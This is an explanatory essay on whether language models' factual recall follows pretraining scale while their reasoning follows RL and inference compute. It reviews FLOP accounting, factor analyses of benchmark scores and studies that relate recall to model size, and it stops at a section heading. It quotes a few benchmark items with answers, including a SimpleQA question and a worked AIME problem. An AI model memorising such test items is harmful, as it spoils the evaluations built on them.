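# Do knowledge and reasoning in language models follow different kinds of training compute?

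## What does it mean for an ability to follow one kind of compute?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters in stages. They first train the model on a very large body of text, then train it further on examples and on problems with rewards for good answers. After training, users can still use more or less computation on each question. For years, forecasters could mostly track only the first stage, because it used nearly all the computation. The later stages have since grown, and it may now matter where the computation goes. One proposal is that it matters a great deal, because a model's memory for facts depends on the first stage and its skill at problems with checkable answers depends on the later ones.

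An ability follows, or depends on, one kind of compute, such as pretraining, if it would improve when a developer increased that kind and held the others fixed, and would stay roughly the same when the developer increased another kind instead. Showing that the ability and the compute rose over the same years isn't enough, because developers tend to increase all kinds of compute at once.

### The stages and what they cost

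In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of its text corpus, which produces a base model. All later training is post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL for short). In a review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this kind of RL the new major stage of 2025.

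In the version of RL that Shen and colleagues use, the model produces eight answers to the same problem. A simple program compares each answer with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. Training then adjusts the parameters so that answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If all eight fail, none is above the average, and the problem provides no training signal. This training can therefore improve the model only on problems it already solves some of the time.

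Researchers count the cost of all this in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The bookkeeping in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) is the standard approximation. Running a model with *N* parameters over one token takes about 2*N* FLOP, and a training step, which also has to work out how to change each parameter, takes about 6*N*. Three formulas follow:

- Pretraining: 6 × *N* × the number of tokens in training.
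- RL: 2 × *N* × the number of sampled tokens, plus 6 × *N* × the number of tokens in the updates.
- Inference: 2 × *N* × the number of tokens the model reads and writes when it answers.

If RL trains on every token it samples, it uses about 8*N* FLOPs per token. Shen and colleagues count 10*N* because their method also runs a frozen reference copy of the model over each answer, to keep the trained model from drifting too far from that copy.

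An invented example gives a sense of proportion. Take a model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Pretraining costs 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Now let RL cover 100,000 problems with 16 answers each, at 10,000 tokens an answer. That comes to 16 billion tokens and about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a five-hundredth of the pretraining bill. The developer could make RL a hundred times larger and add only about a fifth to the total. A single 10,000-token answer after training costs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is tiny, although the user pays it again for every question. (These are my-model-on-a-napkin magnitudes; real runs vary in every one of the numbers.)

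RL compute and inference compute are different quantities, and Toby Ord of the University of Oxford treats them separately, but their effects are hard to distinguish in practice. RL trains a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, so a model with more RL usually writes longer answers too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that part of the advantage of reasoning models comes from the longer answers and not from the training itself. If researchers ignore answer length when they compare models, they attribute both effects to RL.

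*N* also needs a more precise definition for mixture-of-experts models, a design that many recent models use. In these models, large parts of the network come in several parallel versions ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters are all those in the model, while active parameters are those used to process one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion total parameters but about 13 billion active ones, because its router picks two of eight experts. The model needs enough memory for all 47 billion, but the amount of arithmetic depends on the 13 billion, so *N* in the three formulas means active parameters.

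"Pretraining scale" is ambiguous. It can refer to total parameters, tokens of text or FLOP, and these don't always increase together. For example, adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model raises the total parameter count but barely changes the compute per token. Anyone who claims that knowledge follows pretraining scale therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

### Remembering an answer and working one out

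*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. If a model without access to a search engine doesn't have that name stored in its parameters, more reasoning won't produce it.

The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The task is to find the sum of all number bases *b* above 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base *b*, these numbers are *b* + 7 and 9*b* + 7. If *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7, it must also divide the difference between 9(*b* + 7) and 9*b* + 7, which is 56. Since *b* is above 9, *b* + 7 is above 16, so it can only be 28 or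 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is 70. The solver needs to remember very little beyond what a base and a divisor are, but has to put the steps together correctly.

AIME and SimpleQA differ in whether their answers can be derived. Computers can check the answers to both, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes, and each SimpleQA question was written to have one indisputable answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) builds on this difference by calling a fact incompressible when nobody can deduce it from other facts or from regularities in language. Li's example is the founding year of an institution. General knowledge may narrow it to about 500 plausible years, but identifying the right one still takes about 9 bits of stored information. A method for solving problems, by contrast, can be short and still cover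 endless cases, and Li argues that better training can fit more such skill into fewer parameters.

The proposal has a plausible mechanism. Storing facts takes up model capacity, and a model sees most of them in pretraining. RL with a right-or-wrong check is a poor way to teach a name, because the model must produce "Michio Sugeno" before the check can reward it. The same check suits teaching a method quite well, because a method that solves one problem may also solve many others. This doesn't establish the proposal, since RL might also make a model better at retrieving facts it already stores.

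Many tests require both knowledge and reasoning. GPQA is a set of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field got 34% right with over half an hour each and free use of the web, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so looking things up was evidently not enough. A typical problem might describe a chain of chemical reactions and ask for the final product. The solver has to recall what each reagent does and follow the molecule through every step, and a mistake in either task makes the answer wrong.

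Suppose a model recalls the necessary facts on 60% of GPQA questions and reasons correctly on 70% of those. It solves 42% of the test, and lucky guesses on the rest bring its score to about 56%. Perfect reasoning with the same memory would raise the score only to 70%, while perfect memory with the same reasoning would raise it to about 78%. Since either improvement raises the score, a higher GPQA score alone doesn't show which ability improved.

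### From a table of scores to an ability

Researchers measure "knowledge" and "reasoning" indirectly, using a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A latent dimension is an unobserved quantity that they infer from the pattern in those scores. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, a single unobserved number per model will reproduce most of the scores.

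Principal component analysis is the usual way to look for such patterns. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores on which the models differ most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. A benchmark's weight in a component is its loading (some authors rescale the weights first). If all the benchmarks load positively on the first component, it's natural to read that component as general ability. If competition mathematics then loads positively on the second component and fact recall negatively, two models with the same general ability can still differ, with one relatively better at competition mathematics and the other at fact recall.

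The procedure uses only scores, so it can't identify what caused them. If every developer had always increased pretraining and RL compute together, in the same proportion, the models would line up along one dimension even if each input had driven a separate ability. A clear second dimension wouldn't show which input produced it either, because developers also choose different training data.

A further tool turns a hidden ability into a percentage. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use the formula

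score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how steeply the score climbs. This is the logistic curve, a flattened S. When capability equals difficulty the score is 50%. With *a* = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 73%, two units 88% and three units 95%. (On a four-option test the curve should start near 25%, since guessing alone earns that much.) The formula gives each model one number for all benchmarks, which Ho and colleagues openly call a simplification. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes as a general scale of model capability, rests on the same method.

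The shape of the curve matters for any argument about compute, because two models can make equal progress in capability and have very unequal gains in score if one started near the top. One more unit of capability adds 23 points to a score of 50% but only 7 points to a score of 88%.

### The separate-inputs hypothesis and its rivals

OpenAI came close to stating the hypothesis in February 2025, when it released GPT‑4.5, a model whose main novelty was a larger pretraining run. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes unsupervised learning (here mostly pretraining) and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence". It says that unsupervised learning gives models a more accurate picture of the world, while reasoning lets them tackle hard technical and logical problems.

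The separate-inputs hypothesis is that knowledge follows pretraining scale, while verifiable reasoning follows RL and inference compute. It is testable and has a weaker and a stronger version.

- **Weak form:** the inputs differ in weight. Extra pretraining does relatively more for knowledge-heavy benchmarks, and extra RL or inference compute does relatively more for verifiable-reasoning benchmarks. Each input may still help with both.
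- **Strong form:** each ability has its own input. With pretraining fixed, no amount of RL or inference compute changes what a model can recall. With RL and inference compute fixed, more pretraining does nothing for reasoning.

A single solid case of pretraining improving reasoning, with the later inputs held fixed, would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, but it is not very informative until someone estimates how much each kind of compute contributes to each ability.

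One rival view is that a general factor is enough to predict models' abilities, because models differ mainly in overall capability and how a developer achieved it hardly matters. This view allows for some models being relatively stronger at mathematics and others at trivia, as long as those differences are small or too erratic to improve a forecast.

On the other rival view, the inputs differ, but no one can assign each ability to one of them because the inputs multiply one another. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, expressed this intuition to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the day GPT-4.5 was released. "You need knowledge to build reasoning on top of," he says in Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, adding that a model can't learn reasoning from scratch. Suppose ten times more RL raises a weak base model's score by 4 points and a strong one's by 12.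 Without the extra RL, all 12 points disappear, and without the better pretraining, 8 of them do. Those shares add up to 20 points, so the 12-point gain can't be divided between RL and pretraining this way, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

The points in that invented example are percentages, though, and the logistic curve alone can produce such a gap, because the same improvement in ability adds fewer points near the bottom of the curve than in the middle. Evidence that the inputs multiply therefore has to be measured on the scale of underlying ability.

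The weak form is compatible with the multiplying view, because knowledge could depend mostly on pretraining while reasoning depends on pretraining and RL together. The strong form is incompatible with both rival views.

The views' predictions differ most clearly when pretraining stays fixed and RL grows. Something like this may have happened in 2025. In a review that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that model sizes stayed about the same while RL runs became much longer. But models of about the same size may have been pretrained on different data, so this wasn't a clean experiment. The views make the following predictions for a clean experiment.

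| View | Fact recall | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs, strong form | Stays flat | Ability rises equally on weak and strong base models |
| Separate inputs, weak form | Moves a little | Rises much more than fact recall |
| One general factor | Rises along with mathematics, as far as its own curve allows | Rises with overall capability |
| Inputs multiply | Depends on what the base model already stores | Ability rises more on a strong base model than on a weak one |

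A flat fact-recall score is evidence against the general factor only if the test sits on the steep part of its curve, because scores on a test that is far too hard or far too easy would stay flat under any view. GPQA scores should rise under all four views. Under the strong form, they should then stall once missing facts limit them.

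## Do benchmark scores show more than one dimension?

Developers have mixed pretraining, RL and inference compute in different proportions, so if the separate-inputs hypothesis is right, scores from many models should vary along a second dimension, with fact recall at one end and competition mathematics at the other. Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for over a century. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) recounts that Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor of intelligence in 1904, and that Louis Thurstone broke it up into separable abilities in 1938.

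### Three factors or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this question in language models, found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of evaluations. Most of the models were of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers used factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but uses only the variation that several tests share. The three factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance (the spread of scores between models).

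Burnell and colleagues named the factors reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The reasoning factor included grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and pattern puzzles. The comprehension factor included summarising an article and answering questions about a passage, as well as WikiFact, a test of remembered facts. The language-modelling factor covered plain next-token prediction.

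The correlations with training inputs give only limited support to the weak form of the separate-inputs hypothesis. The logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. Instruction tuning, an early kind of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and only 0.23 with comprehension. These differences are uncertain because the sample had only 29 models. The 95% intervals for the correlations with size run from 0.46 to 0.85 for comprehension and from 0.19 to 0.73 for reasoning. Comprehension also isn't the same as knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the comprehension factor also covers commonsense and deductive tasks, and TruthfulQA, which Burnell and colleagues had labelled a knowledge test, loaded on reasoning.

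Two models also dominate the reasoning factor. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next model scored 1.04, and the other 26 scored between −0.60 and 0.61. Anything specific to those two models could have produced much of the factor. The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual measures, as Burnell and colleagues expected with so few models, but a second, Bayesian analysis gave nearly the same groups of tasks.

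With many more models, Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor. For the 2024 journal version, they started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and dropped near-duplicates until 591 remained, each with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. They had expected four abilities beneath a general factor, but that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. The structure that worked had a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a weaker additional factor for the tests of knowledge and reading.

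This extra knowledge-and-reading factor is the closest thing to a knowledge axis in the early work, but it did not follow model size as the separate-inputs hypothesis would suggest. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor and at only 0.11 with the extra factor (0.62 and 0.42 for rank correlations). Above roughly 20 billion parameters, larger models no longer scored higher on the extra factor. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the extra factor includes only the differences in knowledge that the general factor doesn't account for. If larger models know more and also do better at everything else, the gain in knowledge shows up in the general factor.

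One factor or three factors can describe the same table of scores. Suppose a recall test and a mathematics test are each scaled so that the average model scores 0. A model that scores +2 on recall and 0 on mathematics has a general level of +1 (the average of the two) and a tilt of +1 towards recall (half the difference). The pairs (2, 0) and (1, 1) contain the same information, because each can be calculated from the other.

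Switching between different sets of axes for the same factors is called rotation, and it doesn't change how well the model fits the scores. When all tests correlate positively, the first principal component is a general one, with every test loading in the same direction. Burnell and colleagues instead chose a rotation in which each task loads mainly on one factor and the factors may correlate. Their factors correlated at up to 0.51. We can't tell from the scores which set of axes is the real one, so a name like "reasoning" is an interpretation of the tests that load on an axis.

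A little arithmetic shows how close the two studies are. With *K* tests whose average correlation is *r*, the first principal component's share of the variance is

share ≥ (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

Burnell and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks. A general component would therefore account for at least 58% of the variance, which isn't far from the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found, though the methods differ. Both studies predate reasoning models, so neither could have detected an effect of large-scale RL.

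### One number for every benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension and predicts scores with the logistic curve from the previous section. The approach comes from educational testing, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it lets testers compare students who sat different exams. If models A and B were both tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, these overlaps let the index place all three on one scale.

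Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Capability *C* and difficulty *D* affect a prediction only through their difference, so adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty changes nothing. They therefore fixed the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0, and they also fixed its slope at 1. The public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

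With one number per model, the formula reproduced an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues had used these scores in the fit, so the figures don't measure how well the index forecasts scores on an unseen test.

In their results, GPT-4.5, the model with the larger pretraining run, has a capability of 2.09, and OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, has 2.16 at high effort. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores less than 2 points apart, whether the benchmark tests obscure facts or proofs. Even with a slope of 4, the gap is at most 7 points. Under the assumption, any larger difference between what pretraining did for GPT-4.5 and what RL did for o1-mini counts as error.

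Ho and colleagues did find patterns in the errors, but these followed the developer. Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several fell short on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. (Others have since rebuilt the index with four axes.)

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. However, the method rescales each of these indices to the general one, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The indices can therefore show that one model is better at mathematics than another relative to its general ability, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than everything else since the use of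 RL grew.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for further dimensions with a principal component analysis of the index's data. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were positive on all the benchmarks he lists, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

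To decide how many components were real, Burnham compared them with components from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline, and the later ones looked like noise. The second contrasted agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, with two visual benchmarks and the hardest FrontierMath tier. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

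This second component doesn't seem to separate knowledge from reasoning. GPT-4o and o4-mini are both at its low end, even though only o4-mini is a reasoning model. Burnham also merged each model's reasoning settings and kept its best scores, which removed much of the variation in inference compute that might have revealed a reasoning dimension.

A knowledge axis would have been hard to detect anyway, because none of the benchmarks with large weights is a plain test of fact recall. Suppose a table has eleven reasoning tests and one recall test, and recall is uncorrelated with reasoning. The recall test then forms its own component with one-twelfth of the variance, about 8%. Random data with few models regularly produce larger second components, so an analyst would dismiss it as noise. Detecting a knowledge axis takes several recall tests with correlated scores.

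In a simpler analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, so subject matter evidently makes some difference, but not much. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so this comparison doesn't measure knowledge separately either.

Newer benchmarks still produce a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance across ten of them. GPQA Diamond has the highest loading on this factor, 0.94, and the 2025 AIME has 0.87. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, so about a quarter of the variance in AIME scores comes from something more specific or from noise. This set has no plain recall test either.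 The closest are MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which mix knowledge with reasoning.

### Did reasoning models split the general factor?

Krakauer (2026) makes the most direct claim that benchmark scores show more than one dimension, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models and ran a separate principal component analysis for each of four periods. These analyses used four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). Only 22 models had scores on all four.

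| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period covers the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. Krakauer interprets its second component as a contrast between "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA) and "breadth of recall" (MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval). This contrast matches the split between verifiable reasoning and knowledge almost exactly.

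But the last row covers only four models, and a correlation of 0.43 across four models has a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 0.98. Krakauer also ran a permutation test, which shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models to show how large a component arises by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, the first component's share exceeds 64% by chance one time in twenty. With four models, chance components are even larger. So the last period can't establish a general factor or show that it split in two. Krakauer says that the test can't be applied there and that the two-factor structure is only descriptive. In the periods he could test, no second component was significant.

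He also cites a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the last period. An eigenvalue is a component's variance in units of one standardised test, and a common rule of thumb keeps components with eigenvalues above 1. The published value is too high. The eigenvalues for four tests must sum to 4, but the first component's 64% share is 2.56, and adding 1.88 gives 4.44. His formulas divide by *n*, the number of models, in one step and by *n* − 1 in another, which inflates every eigenvalue by a third when *n* is 4. The corrected value is 1.41, which is still above 1 but hardly meaningful with four models.

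The names of the two poles are also doubtful. GPQA is one of the two benchmarks assigned to "depth of search", but it isn't among the four behind the 64% figure. GSM8K is on the recall side, but it consists of word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues found that it loaded at 0.96 on their reasoning factor, and elsewhere in his paper Krakauer groups it with HumanEval as "execution".

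The second component should not be called a recall axis, because MMLU, the main recall test, had a weight of just 0.04 on it when Krakauer added GPQA and analysed the 19 models with complete scores. One can defend a looser grouping of the benchmarks, since *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats recall and reasoning as ends of a continuum, and a strong model may solve familiar word problems largely by routine. Even then, MMLU is the only one of the four benchmarks that leans mainly on knowledge.

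One possible explanation for a second component is that benchmarks differ in difficulty. Suppose three models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4 on a single dimension, and two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 4. Under a logistic formula with a slope of 1, the models score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy benchmark and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.80, although one ability determines both. A component analysis of these percentages would find a small second component that contrasts the easy benchmark with the hard one. Krakauer's data may contain the same effect, because he left the scores as percentages and GSM8K and HumanEval are easier than MATH and GPQA. Burnham transformed his scores to undo the logistic curve before he looked for components.

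The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, but it happened before reasoning models were released. Krakauer attributes it to developers' growing specialisation. Some of it may come from the length of the periods, because a shared upward trend inflates the first component. Suppose two unrelated abilities both improve by 20 points a year, and individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. The two scores then correlate at about 0.84 among models spread evenly over four years, but at about 0.08 among models from a single half-year.

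Krakauer's second period lasts thirteen months and his third only six. Scores on MATH rose by about 34 points a year, so the trend within the second period can't be negligible, although he argues that it is.

He also removed the trend directly by subtracting from each model's score the score expected for its release date. Across the 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%, so the general factor isn't just a product of time. But the 77% isn't a clean estimate of that factor, because compute grew over the same years, and subtracting the effect of the date also subtracts part of any real effect of compute.

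### Why scores rise together

Burnham offers two explanations for the general factor, which he calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single ability underlies tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. Early language models fit this explanation, since training on fairly unselected web text let them overtake specialised programs on many language tasks. The correlations that remain after Krakauer removes the trend also fit it, since among models of the same age, those ahead on one benchmark tend to be ahead on the others.

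In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own unrelated work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on all of them. DeepMind's AlphaGo fits this picture, since it was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. The correlations that remain after detrending fit it too, because a richer developer can pay for more work of every kind than a poorer one can in the same year.

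Burnham takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' spending on RL tasks for particular industries, though he grants that RL might still generalise well. A better test would check whether a benchmark of something unusual correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

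Under either explanation, we still don't know which input drives the general factor. A deep ability could come from pretraining, RL or both. If the factor is contingent, a developer's total budget could produce it without any single input being responsible. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that some factor models differ from simple score averages mainly in the causal direction they imply.

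Correlations between recall and mathematics scores can't show whether the two abilities depend on different kinds of training compute. Suppose recall depends only on pretraining compute and mathematics only on RL compute, but developers who spend more on one also spend more on the other, so the two inputs correlate at 0.8. Now suppose instead that pretraining alone drives a single ability behind both tests, and each test adds enough independent noise to lower their correlation to 0.8. Both hypothetical cases produce the same correlations, and in both the first component explains 90% of the variance. Yet increasing RL compute tenfold while holding pretraining fixed would improve mathematics in the first case and have no effect on either ability in the second.

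Data on the inputs help only when the inputs vary separately. Burnell and colleagues' sample comes close to this with GPT-3, which it includes in four sizes, with and without instruction tuning and training on human feedback. At the three smaller sizes, the tuned and untuned models differ by at most 0.05 on the reasoning factor. At the largest, the reasoning score rises from −0.02 for the original GPT-3 to 3.11 for text-davinci-002, while comprehension rises only from 0.69 to 1.04. Perhaps post-training improves reasoning only when the base model is strong, as the multiplying view holds. But the small models may have been so weak on the reasoning tests that a real gain barely showed, and the two largest models may also have differed in training data. Burnell and colleagues leave the cause open.

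## Does factual knowledge follow pretraining scale?

Scores alone can't show which kind of compute produced an ability, so the next step is to compare them with what developers put into their models. Fact recall is a good place to start because many developers publish the sizes of their models, and size should matter for recall, since a fact that can't be deduced has to be stored in the model.

### How many facts fit in a model

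In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) trained models on controlled datasets of simple facts, such as the capital of the USA, and estimated how many bits of this information the models stored. The limit was 2 bits per parameter, even when they rounded each parameter to 8 bits, so a model's capacity for facts is well below the size of its file. The 2024 preprint estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain combined.

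At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters can hold at most 20 billion bits. An institution's founding year takes 9 bits, so the model could store at most about 2.2 billion such facts. Later work that Li cites puts the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the limit to 4 billion facts. Both limits are too high, since the model also needs parameters for grammar and everything else it does.

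A model may store less knowledge than the bound allows. Allen-Zhu and Li list training duration and data quality among the factors that affect storage. In one of their experiments, adding the name of the source website to the start of each document significantly increased how much a model retained. Knowledge therefore depends on both the number of parameters and the training text, and a large model with little training could know less than a small one with a lot.

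If capacity grows in proportion to parameters, one might expect test scores to do the same. They rise much more slowly, because a few facts come up constantly and most hardly ever do. Suppose there are 10 billion facts, and the second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. This is a power law, and word frequencies follow one quite closely. A model that stores the 100 million most common facts then covers about 80% of all mentions. Storing ten times as many brings it to 90%, and storing all 10 billion to 100%. At 2 bits per parameter and 9 bits per fact, these models need at least 0.45, 4.5 and 45 billion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about the same 10 points, which is what it means for a score to rise with the logarithm of size. (If frequencies fall more steeply, the later steps add less.)

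But this depends on how the test samples facts. On a test that drew uniformly at random from all 10 billion facts, the three models would score 1%, 10% and 100%. Li derives the logarithm from the number of facts above a frequency cutoff, but under a power law that number grows much faster than a logarithm. The argument works for a test that weights facts by how often people mention them, or that spreads its questions evenly from the very common to the very rare.

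### Measuring recall against size

Li's benchmark has 1,400 questions, spread evenly across seven difficulty tiers of 200. The questions range from the capital of Norway in the easiest tier, to the year Hunan Normal University was founded (1938) in the third, to the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the hardest. An automatic filter later removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or wrong answers.

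Across 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of size accounts for 91% of the variance in scores (an R² of 0.910). The fitted line is

score = 24.2% + 15.9% × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

It gives 40% for a model with 10 billion parameters, 56% for 100 billion and 72% for a trillion.

Much of the slope follows from how Li built the test. Li assigned most questions to tiers by testing six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the second tier, for example, if a model with 7.6 billion parameters answers it and one with 0.5 billion doesn't. If every model behaved like these six, a 0.5-billion model would pass one tier of seven (14%) and a trillion-parameter model would pass five (71%). That is a gain of 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the fitted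 slope of 15.9. The real evidence that size matters is that the other models, from 19 developers with different data and methods, fall so close to the same line, which the design didn't guarantee.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result without sorting its questions by model size. The study asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references existed and were relevant. In 16 dense models (models without separate experts) with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the logarithm of size explained 79% of the variance in average quality. The smallest models barely recalled anything. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book with different publication years. Larger models recalled more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled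 correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

Smith and colleagues also estimated the effect of how much people have written about a topic. Their formula for quality is the logistic curve again, with

1.48 × log₁₀(parameters) + 0.46 × log₁₀(works on the topic) − 5.19

in the exponent. Since 0.46 is about a third of 1.48, ten times more published work on a topic does about as much for recall as doubling the model's parameters. The number of published works is only a stand-in for what the models read in training, which the researchers couldn't see. And the two quantities together explain just 60% of the variation across individual models and topics. Models of equal size but different training differed by up to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Smith co-founded the service that checked the references. The other authors carried out the comparison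 with human judgements, and the service never passed a fabricated reference as real.)

Memorisation of text shows the same pattern. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) had models guess the next word in passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and other widely copied works. Across 19 dense models, an index built from these guesses correlated with the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.95. Nearly every developer trains on these works, so differences in training data should matter less here than for obscure facts.

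None of these results separates the effect of model size from that of pretraining compute, because a larger dense model takes more compute to pretrain on the same text. All three fits would look much the same if factual knowledge depended on compute rather than parameter count.

### A replication and what it left standing

Li's study attracted most attention for estimating the size of closed models, whose developers don't disclose their parameters. These estimates come from using the fitted line in reverse, to infer a model's size from its score. They are sensitive to small errors, because a tenfold change in size changes the score by only 15.9 points. An error of 5 points in the score therefore changes the estimated size by a factor of two.

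The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had almost 10 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran the analysis and found two serious faults, one of them in the scoring. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer and stated that a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code replaced negative tier scores with zero. A small model that got 20 of 200 questions right, got 120 wrong and declined the rest should have scored −50%, but the code would have recorded 0. This raised small models' scores most, because they more often answer wrongly instead of declining. Raising their scores flattened the line relating score to model size, so the same high score implied a much larger model.

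The two researchers also found a fault in the questions. They flagged 131 of the 1,400, mostly because several people or places shared a name, and the problem was worst among the hard questions. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters and the R² on open models from 0.917 to 0.815. The researchers took the drop in the estimate as a sign that the method can't support such numbers, including their own 1.5 trillion. The method's author conceded that it could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

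The current version drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative. Li now estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters, an honest range but not a very informative one. According to the paper's acknowledgements, a coding agent did the planning, coding, experiments and writing under the author's spoken direction, which makes the outside check more valuable.

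The problems almost entirely affect closed models. The relation between recall and size is based on open models, whose sizes are known, and it stayed strong under the stricter scoring. The replication also tested whether recall at a given size had improved over time, and that result held in every check.

### Recall at a fixed size

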